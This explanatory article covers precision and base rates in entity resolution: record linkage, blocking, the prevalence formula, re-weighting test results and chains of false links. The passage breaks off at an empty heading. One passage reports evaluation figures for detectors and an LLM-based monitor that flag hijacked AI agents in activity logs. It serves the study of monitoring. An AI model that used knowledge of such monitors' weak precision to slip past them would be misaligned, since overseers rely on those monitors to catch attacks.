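# Precision in searches for rare matches: base rates, large candidate pools and misleading test samples

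## Matching records and measuring the errors

Entity resolution is the task of deciding which records refer to the same person, company or object when no shared identification number settles the question. Statisticians more often call it record linkage, and engineers who look for repeated entries in a single database call it deduplication. Census offices use it to count each resident once, and banks use it to check their customers against sanctions lists. Faces and online accounts pose the same problem, since one person may appear in two photographs or use two usernames.

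A match is a pair of records that belong to the same real person or thing. Any other pair is a non-match. Some authors also call a pair a match if a program has only classified it as one. *Quality assessment in data linkage*, by Doidge, Christen and Harron, uses "match" for a true match and "link" for a pair the program has classified as a match, which may be wrong.

*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes the first computer program for matching records, which dates from 1959. Newcombe and colleagues used it to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia with 114,471 marriage records, and it processed ten records a minute. The program found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and about 0.7 percent of the pairs it linked were wrong.

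The definitions in this section use an invented example, a town library with 1,000 records in its membership register. Fifty people have joined twice, so the register describes 950 people. One of them appears as "Margaret Ellis, born 3 May 1961, 14 Mill Lane" and again as "Maggie Elis, born 3 May 1961, 41 Mill Lane". The librarian wants to merge these two records. Merging either with the record of Margaret's daughter would be a mistake, but the daughter is also called Margaret Ellis, also lives at 14 Mill Lane and left her date of birth blank. Real data contain pairs that are just as hard to judge. Binette and Steorts reproduce two entries from a United Nations list of people killed in El Salvador's civil war, "Julian Andres Ramos Rojas" and "Jiliam Rmaos", with the same date of death and the same municipality. Scanning errors probably garbled the second name, but the entries could still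 describe either one man or a father and son.

### Finding all duplicates, or searching for one person

If the librarian wants to find every duplicate in the register, every pair of records is a candidate. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* records, which comes to 499,500 for the library.

Suppose instead that someone comes to the desk and thinks she may have joined years ago, so the librarian searches the 1,000 records for hers. Her details are the query, and the 1,000 records are the candidate pool, the set that may contain her match. This takes only 1,000 comparisons, but there may be no match to find, because she may never have joined. *End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data* (Christophides, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2019) describes the query form as deciding whether a new description belongs to something already in the collection or to something new. Linking two separate files,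 such as births and marriages, amounts to running a query against one file for each record in the other.

Face recognition mostly takes the query form. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US standards agency NIST, Grother (2026) describes two ways to run such a search. In an "investigation", the system returns a ranked list of candidates, perhaps eight, and a person reviews the list, so a wrong candidate takes up some of the reviewer's time. In "lights out" operation, the system returns only candidates whose score clears a set threshold, and nobody checks the result, so a wrong candidate becomes a wrong identification.

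### The usual steps

Most systems begin with blocking, a fast first filter that discards most pairs before the classifier compares the rest. The simplest version puts two records in the same block only if they agree exactly on chosen fields, such as year of birth, and the system never compares records from different blocks. Newcombe's program blocked on Soundex, a code that gives similar-sounding surnames the same label.

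In *Assessing Deduplication and Data Linkage Quality*, Christen and Goiser (2005) worked with 175,211 records of mothers giving birth in New South Wales, which make about 15.3 billion pairs. Blocking left 759,773 of them, around 0.005 percent, but it also discarded 33 of the 8,841 true matches. No later step can recover a discarded match, so designers try to give each match several chances to get through blocking. *A Robust and Efficient Pipeline for Enterprise-Level Large-Scale Entity Resolution* (Kannangara, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that forms blocks on every combination of the chosen fields, so that two records with different addresses can still be compared if they share a phone number. The system skips any block above a size limit (1,000 records worked well for customer profiles), since a block of everyone with a common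 surname would bring back the comparisons that blocking is meant to avoid. It has handled up to 15.7 million records.

Next the system scores each surviving pair. The classical method, which Fellegi and Sunter formalised in 1969, compares how often matching and non-matching pairs agree on each field. Suppose that 95 percent of matching pairs agree on year of birth, against 2 percent of non-matching pairs. Agreement is then 47.5 times as common among matches, so the system adds the logarithm of 47.5 to the score when the years agree. When they disagree, it adds a negative number calculated in the same way. Some versions also give more credit for agreement on a rare surname than on a common one. Adding up the fields assumes that agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another, both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. The Ellis household violates this assumption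 because the mother and daughter share an address for the same reason that they share a surname, so the score counts the same evidence twice.

Newer systems learn the score from labelled pairs, or give both records to a language model and ask whether they match. A high score does not prove a match. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested a matcher that a sanctions database had used in production. It gave a score of 0.98, close to the maximum, to two men on a Pakistani government list. The men share a name and a country but have different fathers and national identity numbers.

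The system then accepts every pair whose score reaches a threshold and rejects the rest. The threshold is a policy choice for whoever runs the system. Some designs use two thresholds and send the pairs that score between them to human reviewers, though with millions of records there can be hundreds of thousands of pairs to review.

The last step is grouping, or clustering. If the system accepts the pairs (a, b) and (b, d), all three records should belong to one person, so grouping adds the pair (a, d), even if the system never compared those two records or compared and rejected them. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (Barnes, 2014) recommends counting errors over all pairs inside the final groups, including pairs joined only through a third record. With this method, a single false link between a group of two records and a group of three creates six false pairs.

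### The table of counts

Suppose the library's system compares all 499,500 pairs, with no blocking or grouping, and accepts 60 of them. Someone who knows the members well checks its decisions.

| | Same person | Different people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 true positives | 20 false positives | 60 |
| Rejected | 10 false negatives | 499,430 true negatives | 499,440 |
| Total | 50 | 499,450 | 499,500 |

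Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are true matches, here 40/60, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of true matches that the system accepts, here 40/50, or 80 percent. Medical writers call precision the positive predictive value and recall the sensitivity. Recall is also called the true-positive rate. The 1959 program had a recall of 98.3 percent and a precision of 99.3 percent.

The false-positive rate is the share of non-matching pairs that the system wrongly accepts. Here it is 20/499,450, or 0.004 percent. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted pairs that are wrong, which is 20/60, or 33 percent. Both fractions count the same 20 errors, but the second is more than 8,000 times larger because its denominator is the number of accepted pairs rather than the number of non-matching pairs.

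Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of true matches among all the pairs examined. For the library it is 50/499,500, or about one pair in 10,000. The value depends on which pairs one counts. In the New South Wales birth records, about one pair in 1.7 million is a match, but among the pairs that survived blocking, about one in 86 is. Anyone quoting a prevalence or false-positive rate therefore needs to specify whether it refers to the pairs before or after blocking. The 33 matches lost in blocking also count as false negatives when calculating recall, even though the classifier never processed them.

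*A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* reports counts from a linkage of English hospital records of mothers and their babies. The mothers' records were known from better identifiers for 72,817 babies. The algorithm linked 72,520 of these babies and got 71,884 right, for a precision of 99.1 percent and a recall of 98.7 percent. It missed 933 true matches because it left 297 babies unlinked and linked 636 to the wrong record. When each record has exactly one true partner, a wrong link counts as both a false positive and a missed match.

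Many studies condense precision and recall into one number, F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73 for the library. An ordinary average would overrate systems that accept pairs indiscriminately. A system that accepts every pair has a recall of 100 percent, so its ordinary average is at least 50 percent. The Stanford NLP Group's textbook on information retrieval calculates that the harmonic mean for this strategy is 0.02 percent when one document in 10,000 is relevant.

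Systems that make different errors can have the same F1. If the library's system had accepted 38 pairs and been right about 32 of them, its precision would have been 84 percent and its recall 64 percent, but its F1 would not have changed. Christen, Ziyad and Nanayakkara (2025), in *Consistently evaluating data linkage classification results*, warn that such coincidences can lead an organisation to pick the worse classifier. They propose that users state the highest error rates they can accept and then look for the range of thresholds that keeps errors below those rates. Doidge and colleagues advise against using F1 to judge linkage quality at all. At the least, it should be reported with precision and recall. The older sanctions matcher in the test by Smith and colleagues had an F1 of 91.3 percent, but it took the separate figures, 99.4 percent recall and 84.5 percent precision, to show that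 nearly all its mistakes were wrong acceptances.

### Moving the threshold

The 60 accepted pairs come from one setting of the threshold. The librarian could raise it to accept only near-identical records, or lower it to catch more of the misspellings.

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 1 | 96% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Middle | 40 | 20 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
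| Low | 48 | 192 | 20% | 96% | 0.33 |

A precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, because the system keeps every pair it had already accepted. Precision usually falls, because the extra pairs have lower scores and more of them are wrong, but it can rise at some steps, so real curves often have small bumps. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) points out that a classifier that scores pairs at random produces a flat line whose height equals the prevalence. For the library, that line is at 0.01 percent, so even at the low threshold, where four of every five accepted pairs are wrong, precision is about 2,000 times what random scoring would give.

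The best operating point on the curve depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Doidge and colleagues give two examples. When staff are tracing people who may have been exposed to an infection, a missed match is the worse error, and they can weed out false links later. False links do more harm when the matches are used to contact people about a sensitive health condition, because a letter could go to the wrong person.

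### Why accuracy says little

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, counting true negatives as well as true positives. At the middle threshold, the library's system makes 30 errors in 499,500 decisions, an accuracy of 99.994 percent. A system that accepts nothing misses all 50 duplicates but makes no other errors, so its accuracy is 99.990 percent. That is higher than the 99.961 percent accuracy at the low threshold, where the library's system finds 48 of the 50 duplicates but makes 194 errors.

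Larger databases make the distortion worse. Christen and Goiser imagine linking 5 million hospital patients to 1 million people involved in car accidents, with 700,000 people appearing in both files. Their hypothetical algorithm accepts 900,000 pairs, of which 650,000 are correct. Its precision is 72.2 percent, but its accuracy over all 5 trillion possible pairs is 99.999994 percent. Accepting no pairs at all would give an accuracy of 99.999986 percent. Both accuracy figures are high because nearly all the pairs are true negatives, and almost all of those are pairs that no reasonable system would treat as candidates.

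Christen and Goiser recommend dropping both accuracy and the false-positive rate because both include true negatives in their denominators. In their example, the false-positive rate is 0.000005 percent. The rate is nearly impossible to interpret as a measure of a system's quality, but multiplying it by the number of non-matching pairs gives the expected number of false positives.

Every figure so far has depended on knowing which pairs really match. Nobody knows this for a whole population, or the system would not be needed. Evaluators therefore compute precision on a test set, a limited number of records or pairs whose true status they have established. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a system for telling apart the inventors named on US patents, and describes the problem as extrapolating from small samples to a database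 with millions of records. Users care about deployed precision, the precision on the full population where the system operates. If a system reaches 99 percent precision on its test set, what can anyone conclude about its deployed precision?

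## Why precision depends on how rare true matches are

A test precision of 99 percent is almost no guide to deployed precision unless we also know what share of the test pairs were true matches. If half of them were, the test had one wrong pair for every right one. A real population may have ten thousand wrong pairs for every right one. With exactly the same error rates in both settings, a system that reached 99 percent precision in the test can be wrong about nearly all the pairs it accepts in use.

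### The formula

Suppose a system compares *N* pairs. Let π stand for the prevalence, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate. The pairs include π*N* matches, and the system accepts a share *R* of them, which makes π*RN* true positives. They also include (1 − π)*N* non-matches, and the system accepts a share *F* of those, which makes (1 − π)*FN* false positives. Dividing the true positives by all the accepted pairs gives the precision, and *N* cancels:

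precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

For the town library, π is 50/499,500, *R* is 0.8 and *F* is 20/499,450. The formula gives a precision of 67 percent, the same as the table of counts.

The relation is often easier to use as odds. Odds of 2 to 1 on a match mean two matches for every non-match, or a probability of two thirds. Dividing the true positives by the false positives gives

odds after acceptance = π/(1 − π) × *R*/*F*

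The first factor is the odds that a pair matches before the system evaluates it. The second, recall divided by the false-positive rate, is the likelihood ratio. In the library, multiplying starting odds of 1 to 9,989 by a likelihood ratio of about 19,978 gives odds of 2 to 1 that a flagged pair is a true match.

The odds form separates the effect of the system from that of the population. Accepting a candidate multiplies the odds that it is a true match by the same factor in every population, as long as *R* and *F* stay the same, but the odds before acceptance can differ enormously between populations.

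### One system at four prevalences

A system with a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent has a likelihood ratio of 90. The table shows what such a system accepts from a million pairs.

| Prevalence | Matches accepted | Non-matches accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
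| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Once matches are rare, nearly all pairs are non-matches, so the number of false positives stays close to 10,000 as prevalence falls further. The number of true positives keeps shrinking, so each tenfold drop in prevalence cuts precision by a factor of nearly ten.

Better recall barely raises precision when true matches are rare. In the bottom row of the table, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.9 to 1.0 percent. Brabec and Machlica (2018) point out in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* that with one match for every hundred non-matches and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, even a system that finds every match has a precision of only 50 percent.

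Only a lower false-positive rate makes a real difference. A precision of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and a recall of 0.9, the odds form requires

9 = (1/9,999) × (0.9/*F*)

so *F* has to be about 0.00001, or one wrong acceptance in every 100,000 non-matching pairs. That is a thousand times lower than the 1 percent the system started with, and a test with a few thousand non-matching pairs could not tell it from a rate ten times higher.

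### The better system can change

Prevalence can also determine which of two systems looks better. Suppose system A has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, while system B has a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.001.

| | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1 in 2 | F1 at 1 in 2 | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | F1 at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 95.0% | 0.95 | 1.9% | 0.04 |
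| B | 700 | 99.9% | 0.82 | 41.2% | 0.52 |

B has the higher precision at any prevalence because its likelihood ratio is higher. On a balanced test the difference matters little, since nearly all the pairs that either system accepts are true matches, and A has the higher F1 because it finds more of the matches. When only one pair in 1,000 is a true match, A returns about 53 wrong pairs for every right one, while B returns about three wrong pairs for every two right ones. B has the higher F1 when prevalence is below about 12 percent.

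Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show the same kind of reversal with pairs of hypothetical classifiers. They warn that a researcher could choose a test prevalence at which a favoured method scores higher. To address this, they suggest plotting F1 against prevalence, with prevalence on a logarithmic scale, so that readers can look up the F1 for their own prevalence.

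A and B could also be one system at two thresholds, in which case a threshold chosen on balanced data will be too permissive for a population where matches are rare. This happened to a classifier that screens satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel beneath the surface of the ocean. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports that its developers trained it on equal numbers of images with and without waves, before anyone knew that only about one operational image in twenty contains them. At the default threshold, its precision was 79.4 percent when the results were weighted to equal numbers of each kind of image, but 19.2 percent on the images that experts had checked. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the false positives from 26,472 to 6,193 and increased precision to 46.4 percent, while recall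 fell from 96.3 to 81.8 percent.

### Why one curve moves and another stays put

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. Recall is calculated only from the matches and the false-positive rate only from the non-matches, so discarding nine tenths of the non-matches at random does not change the curve, apart from sampling noise. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen non-match. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, whatever the prevalence.

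A precision-recall curve plots recall against precision instead of the false-positive rate, so it falls as matches become rarer. Average precision, the usual one-number summary of the curve, also falls. It is calculated by lowering the threshold step by step, multiplying the precision at each step by the recall gained there, and adding the products. A perfect ranking has an average precision of 1 at any prevalence, while random scores give an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence.

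In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) drew simulated scores for matches and non-matches from fixed distributions. They changed only the ratio of matches to non-matches, from 1:1 to 1:9 to 1:99, with 10,000 items each time and 1,000 repetitions. The area under the ROC curve stayed constant, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. In one example, the same point on the ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 at 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99. They also tried to remove the effect of prevalence from the precision-recall area by subtracting a random classifier's score or dividing by it. Neither worked, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

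As a result, usefulness can vary widely even when the ROC area is high. A simulated rare-class problem in *Metrics reloaded* (2022) has an ROC area of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, reports a detector for a rare heart condition with the same ROC area but an average precision of 0.595, though the positive recordings in the test came from only 14 people. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculated average precision at several prevalences for detectors that check AI agents' activity logs for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector, with an ROC area of 0.879, had an average precision of 0.523 when 10 percent of sessions were attacks and 0.156 when 1 percent were. When 2 percent were attacks, its precision at its working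 threshold was 7.6 percent.

Researchers disagree about whether to use ROC or precision-recall curves when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots mislead readers in such data, because people misjudge what a small false-positive rate means. Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve loses no information, since anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from any point on it. Both claims are correct, but comparing systems tested on different data requires a measure that does not change with the proportion of positives, while deciding whether to deploy a system requires knowing the precision its users will get. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) accepts that precision-recall curves may suit the aims of a deployment better, but denies that this makes the area under them the better measure in every imbalanced problem.

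Another weakness of the ROC area for rare matches is that it averages over thresholds nobody would use. Brabec and Machlica give the example of network security, where the highest tolerable false-positive rate may be 1 in 10,000, which would make 99.99 percent of the area irrelevant. In the test by Abbasi and colleagues, a monitor built on a language model had a slightly larger ROC area than a simple regression model (0.856 against 0.830), but at a prevalence of 1 percent its average precision was about half as high (0.048 against 0.098). Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area only up to a chosen false-positive rate, and use 10 percent in their example. That limit would still be far too high for a search in which one pair in 10,000 matches, because a system with a false-positive rate of 10 percent would have a precision below 0.1 percent.

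A change in prevalence can reverse the order of two systems on average precision only if their ROC curves cross. If one system's curve lies above the other's everywhere, that system has a lower false-positive rate, and so higher precision, at every level of recall, whatever the prevalence. Their order on F1 at fixed thresholds can reverse even if the curves don't cross, because the two systems could be operating at different points on the same curve.

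### Re-weighting a test result

A test set does not need the same prevalence as the population, because the precision can be adjusted afterwards. Brabec and Machlica give the adjustment in terms of the counts from the test:

adjusted precision = *aTP* / (*aTP* + *bFP*)

Here *TP* and *FP* are the true and false positives in the test. The weight *a* is the real prevalence divided by the test prevalence, and *b* is the real share of non-matches divided by their share in the test.

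Suppose a test contains 1,000 matches and 1,000 non-matches, and the system accepts 900 of the matches and 10 of the non-matches. Its test precision is 98.9 percent. For a population in which one pair in 1,000 matches, *a* is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and *b* is 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. Multiplying the 900 true positives by *a* gives 1.8, and multiplying the 10 false positives by *b* gives 19.98. The adjusted precision is therefore 8.3 percent, in line with the earlier table.

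With odds, a reader can make the same adjustment from a published precision and the share of test pairs that were true matches, without knowing recall or the false-positive rate. A precision of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1. If half of the test pairs matched, the odds of a match before acceptance were 1 to 1. In a population with one match per 10,000 pairs, they are 1 to 9,999. Dividing 99 by 9,999 gives odds of about 0.01 to 1, or a precision of about 1 percent. If only one test pair in 10,000 had matched, precision would still be 99 percent. This method fails when a test found no false positives. The calculation then gives a precision of 100 percent however rare matches are, but only because the test was too small to catch an error.

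Applying the adjustment at every threshold gives a precision-recall curve for the new prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues obtained their average precision figures this way.

Some evaluators instead discard test pairs until the test set has the prevalence they want. Brabec and colleagues advise against this. They tested how well a standard image classifier picked out agama lizards, which appear in 1 in 1,000 of their test images. They estimated its performance at a prevalence of 1 in 100 both by re-weighting the full test set and by discarding most of the images without agamas at random, which they repeated 30 times. The 30 precision-recall curves from the random discards scattered widely around the re-weighted curve, even though each came from 5,000 images. Discarding non-matches removes evidence about the false-positive rate, the quantity that most affects precision when matches are rare.

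Re-weighting requires the real prevalence, which is often known only roughly. When matches are rare, the odds that an accepted item is a true match are almost proportional to prevalence, so an estimate that is three times too high makes the calculated odds about three times too high. Brabec and colleagues therefore recommend plotting precision over a range of prevalences. Re-weighting also doesn't improve the system. Pinelo and colleagues note that rescaling a classifier's scores for a new prevalence keeps the items in the same order, so precision at any fixed level of recall doesn't change.

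### One detector on three pools

Few studies have checked the formula against a real deployment, because people who use a detector can rarely identify its false positives. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) studied a detector whose false positives they could identify. Their detector tries to find the times of important economic announcements, rather than matching records, by scanning the price of futures on the S&P 500 share index for sudden moves. Official calendars list when those announcements took place, so Huang and colleagues could mark each detection as right or wrong.

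The detector ran on three pools of candidate times. The first held the 140 meetings on the US central bank's calendar, all of which produced an announcement. The second held 200 first Fridays of the month, the usual day for US employment figures, and 82 percent were actual release dates. The third held 1,569 business days from the middle of each month, when inflation figures come out, and only 10.5 percent were actual release dates.

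| Pool | Prevalence | Detections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank meetings | 1.00 | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays | 0.82 | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Mid-month business days | 0.105 | 596 | 109 | 18% |

The detector's measured precision on the third pool was 18.3 percent, close to the 17.7 percent predicted by the formula. Treating precision as a fixed property of the detector, and so averaging the figures from the first two pools, would have given a prediction of 95.5 percent.

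The first prediction is an example of the base-rate fallacy, the habit of judging a case by the evidence about it while neglecting how common such cases are. Huang and colleagues credit the name to the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, who published *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* in 1980.

Huang and colleagues gave the formula the third pool's own recall, which a real forecaster could not have known before checking that pool. The counts imply that recall varied, from 90 percent in the first pool to 68 percent in the second and 66 percent in the third. For the false-positive rate, they used a theoretical value of 36.1 percent, which they derived from a programming error. The detector compared price moves over two minutes with a measure of variation over one second without the necessary scaling, so it fired on about one ordinary period in three.

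A forecast without this help would still have been close. In the second pool alone, recall was 68 percent and the false-positive rate was 31 percent, since the detector accepted 11 of the 36 dates with no announcement. The formula predicts a precision of about 21 percent from those values and the third pool's prevalence. Using the first pool's recall of 90 percent and the theoretical false-positive rate instead raises the prediction only to 23 percent. The gap in precision between 95.5 and 18.3 percent therefore comes almost entirely from the difference in prevalence.

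The first pool also shows how a badly broken detector can pass a test. There were no false dates among the 140 meetings, so the detector could not make a false detection, and its perfect precision did not measure its false-positive rate. When Huang and colleagues simulated a prevalence of 2 percent, the faulty detector's precision was 5.3 percent, compared with 88.2 percent for a detector with the correct scaling.

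### When recall and the false-positive rate also change

Every prediction so far assumes that *R* and *F* keep their values when prevalence changes. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) states this assumption formally as "weak prior probability shift". The scores of matches must have the same distribution in the test as in the population, and so must the scores of non-matches. The records themselves may differ as long as both of these conditions hold.

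Whether this holds depends on how the test sample came to differ from the population. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, distinguish selection by label from selection by features. If evaluators sample at random from all the matches and, separately, from all the non-matches, only the proportions change, so re-weighting is valid. If they select records by their contents, for example by keeping only complete records or only one region, they may change *R* and *F* too.

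Changes in the population can have the same effect. Suppose the town library scans in a box of old paper forms. Many of the people on the forms are already members, so the prevalence of duplicates rises. Scanning errors also make the new duplicates harder to recognise, so recall falls. If the library then merges with one in a village where half the families share three surnames, the false-positive rate rises.

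Medical researchers have studied this problem most, under the name "spectrum effect". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are a matter of degree and that tests err mostly on people near the diagnostic cut-off. A population with a different prevalence usually also has a different share of these borderline people, so the error rates change. In one of their hypothetical examples, a test evaluated on 40 hospital patients with a bacterial infection and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic has a recall of 97 percent and a false-positive rate of 3 percent. At the 10 percent prevalence of a family doctor's practice, those rates imply a precision of 78 percent. When the test is evaluated in the general population, its recall is 72 percent and its false-positive rate is 8 percent, which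 lowers the precision at the same prevalence to 50 percent.

In real studies, recall and the false-positive rate do change with prevalence. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found a statistically significant link between prevalence and at least one of the two rates in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and found that higher prevalence went with higher recall and a higher false-positive rate. Both rates would therefore tend to fall when a test moves from a clinic full of suspected cases to a screening programme, where the disease is rarer. A lower false-positive rate raises precision, so the formula can be too pessimistic. In one simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, the likelihood ratio changed about tenfold over the range of prevalences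 tested and was highest where the disease was rarest.

Pinelo and colleagues built a successor to the satellite classifier, and its precision in use was lower than they had forecast. They tested it once on a sealed set in which 5 percent of the images contained waves. Precision was 92.7 percent and recall 82.7 percent, and they registered these figures as a forecast before deployment. In the first five weeks of use, precision was 79.4 percent and recall 66.9 percent. Prevalence cannot explain the lower precision, because waves were more common in those weeks, appearing in 18.6 percent of the images that experts checked. At that prevalence, the sealed set's error rates would have given a precision of about 98 percent. The published counts imply that the false-positive rate rose from 0.34 percent to about 4 percent.

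Part of that rise probably comes from the way experts chose images to check. Images that the classifier scores highly are more likely to enter the review queue, so the non-waves there are harder to classify than non-waves in general. But an earlier check had already found a false-positive rate of 1 percent, three times the sealed set's, and an adjusted precision of 81 percent. That check used images that experts had verified about ten days after the developers fixed the test data, and these also came from a selected pool. The ROC area fell only slightly, from 0.993 to 0.987, so a small change in ranking came with a large change in the false-positive rate, which matters most here.

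In record matching, the false-positive rate *F* also depends on which pairs are counted. Suppose blocking reduces the library's 499,500 pairs to 5,000 without losing any of the 50 matches, and the classifier accepts the same 40 matches and 20 non-matches as before. Prevalence rises from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.004 percent to 0.4 percent. Precision is still 67 percent because the accepted pairs are the same. Combining the prevalence before blocking with the false-positive rate after it would give a precision of about 2 percent, which is wrong for both sets. Prevalence and *F* have to refer to the same set of pairs, and the non-matches in the test have to resemble the ones in that set.

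An error in the assumption matters less the further the system is from being usable. With a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, precision at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 is 0.9 percent. If the true likelihood ratio were ten times higher than the one measured in the test, as large a shift as in the medical simulation, precision would still be only 8.3 percent. For half of the accepted pairs to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be more than a hundred times lower than the measured rate.

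## What happens when the pool of candidates grows

Prevalence tends to fall as a database grows, so a matching system with constant error rates will usually lose precision even if the kind of records in the database stays the same.

Prevalence among pairs is easy to confuse with the size of the candidate pool and with the query match rate, the share of queries that have at least one true match in the pool.

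Suppose 100 people come to the town library thinking they may have joined before, and 30 of them have. The query match rate is 30 percent. Searching 1,000 records for each person takes 100,000 comparisons. If each returning member has one old record, 30 of those comparisons are matches, a prevalence of 0.03 percent. With a pool of 10,000 records, the query match rate could still be 30 percent, but prevalence would be 0.003 percent.

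### Duplicates in one database

When a system searches a database for every duplicate, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. The number of matches usually grows only in proportion to the number of records, because most new records describe new people. Suppose there is one matching pair for every ten records, and the system has 90 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

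| Records | Pairs | True positives | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 900 | 500 | 64% |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 9,000 | 50,000 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 90,000 | 5 million | 1.8% |

Each tenfold increase in records multiplies the true positives by ten and the false positives by a hundred. If *d* is the number of matching pairs per record and *n* the number of records, the odds that an accepted pair is a true match are approximately

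2*dR*/(*nF*)

In this example the odds are 18,000/*n*, so half of the accepted pairs are wrong once the database reaches 18,000 records. Keeping precision at 95 percent for a million records would require a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 million. Binette and colleagues give this quadratic growth as one reason good results on a small benchmark may not hold for a full database.

Blocking only partly prevents this. If a system blocks on year of birth, the number of blocks stays the same as the database grows, so the number of pairs within blocks still grows with the square of the number of records. Blocking mostly removes pairs the classifier would have rejected anyway, while two strangers with the same name and year of birth stay in the same block. A cap on block size, like the Australian bank's limit of 1,000 records, keeps the number of pairs to at most a fixed multiple of the number of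 records, but the system can then miss matches in the blocks it skips.

The calculation also holds only if new records describe new people. If a fixed group of 1,000 inventors keeps filing patents at similar rates, the number of matching pairs also grows with the square of the number of records, so prevalence settles near 1 in 1,000.

### Chains of false links

The table gives the precision for accepted pairs before grouping. Grouping can make precision much worse, because it joins everyone connected by a chain of accepted pairs.

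In the example, the average record has 0.01 false links when there are 1,000 records, one when there are 100,000, and ten when there are a million. While the average is well below one, most chains stop after joining two or three people. If false links fall at random, a standard result on random networks says that a single giant group appears once the average passes one. Its share of the records, *s*, satisfies

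*s* = 1 − e^(−*cs*)

where *c* is the average number of links per record. At 200,000 records *c* is 2, and the giant group holds about 80 percent of the database. At a million records it holds nearly everyone. Grouping then accepts almost all of the 500 billion pairs, and precision falls from 1.8 percent to the prevalence, which is 1 in 5 million. Real false links concentrate among similar records, so a clump may form earlier around a common surname while people with rare names stay separate.

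Some systems also merge records as they go, which can speed up the chaining. Barnes, Miller and Dubrawski (2015) give an example of why designers do this in *Performance Bounds for Pairwise Entity Resolution*. Two records, "John D." and "J. Doe", share a phone number. A third, "John Doe", has no phone number, and neither partial name may be enough to match it. Merging the first two records gives the system the full name, so it can match the third. But a false merge also makes further matches easier. The merged record contains two people's names and phone numbers, so it resembles more of the remaining records than either person's record did. In the kind of system that Barnes and colleagues study, merging can add possible matches but never rules any out. They call the resulting run of false merges a "snowball effect".

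They demonstrated it with synthetic records, each made by adding random noise to the features of an invented person or thing. They tuned a matcher on 100 records, and it had nearly perfect precision and recall on a test set of similar size. As they added records of new entities to the test set, precision fell steeply, until the system merged the entire dataset into a single entity. The matcher could still tell the entities apart, since nearly perfect results were possible on the larger sets with different settings from those tuned on 100 records.

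Barnes and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the expected precision after grouping. It is the precision of the direct matches, re-weighted from the test prevalence to that of the full database, multiplied by the share of pairs in the final groups that the matcher accepted directly, without going through a third record. If the re-weighted precision is 90 percent and the matcher directly accepted 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs in the final groups, at least 54 percent of the 10,000 pairs should be right. The limit is conservative because it counts every pair joined only through a chain as an error.

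Choosing the settings that maximised this limit, rather than the score on the small set, greatly improved results on the larger synthetic sets. However, the limit depends on an estimate of prevalence in the full database, and the uncertainty grew with the difference in size between the small set and the database. In some experiments the estimated limit was higher than the true precision. Other fixes change the grouping, for example by requiring more than one link before joining two groups.

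### Searching for one person

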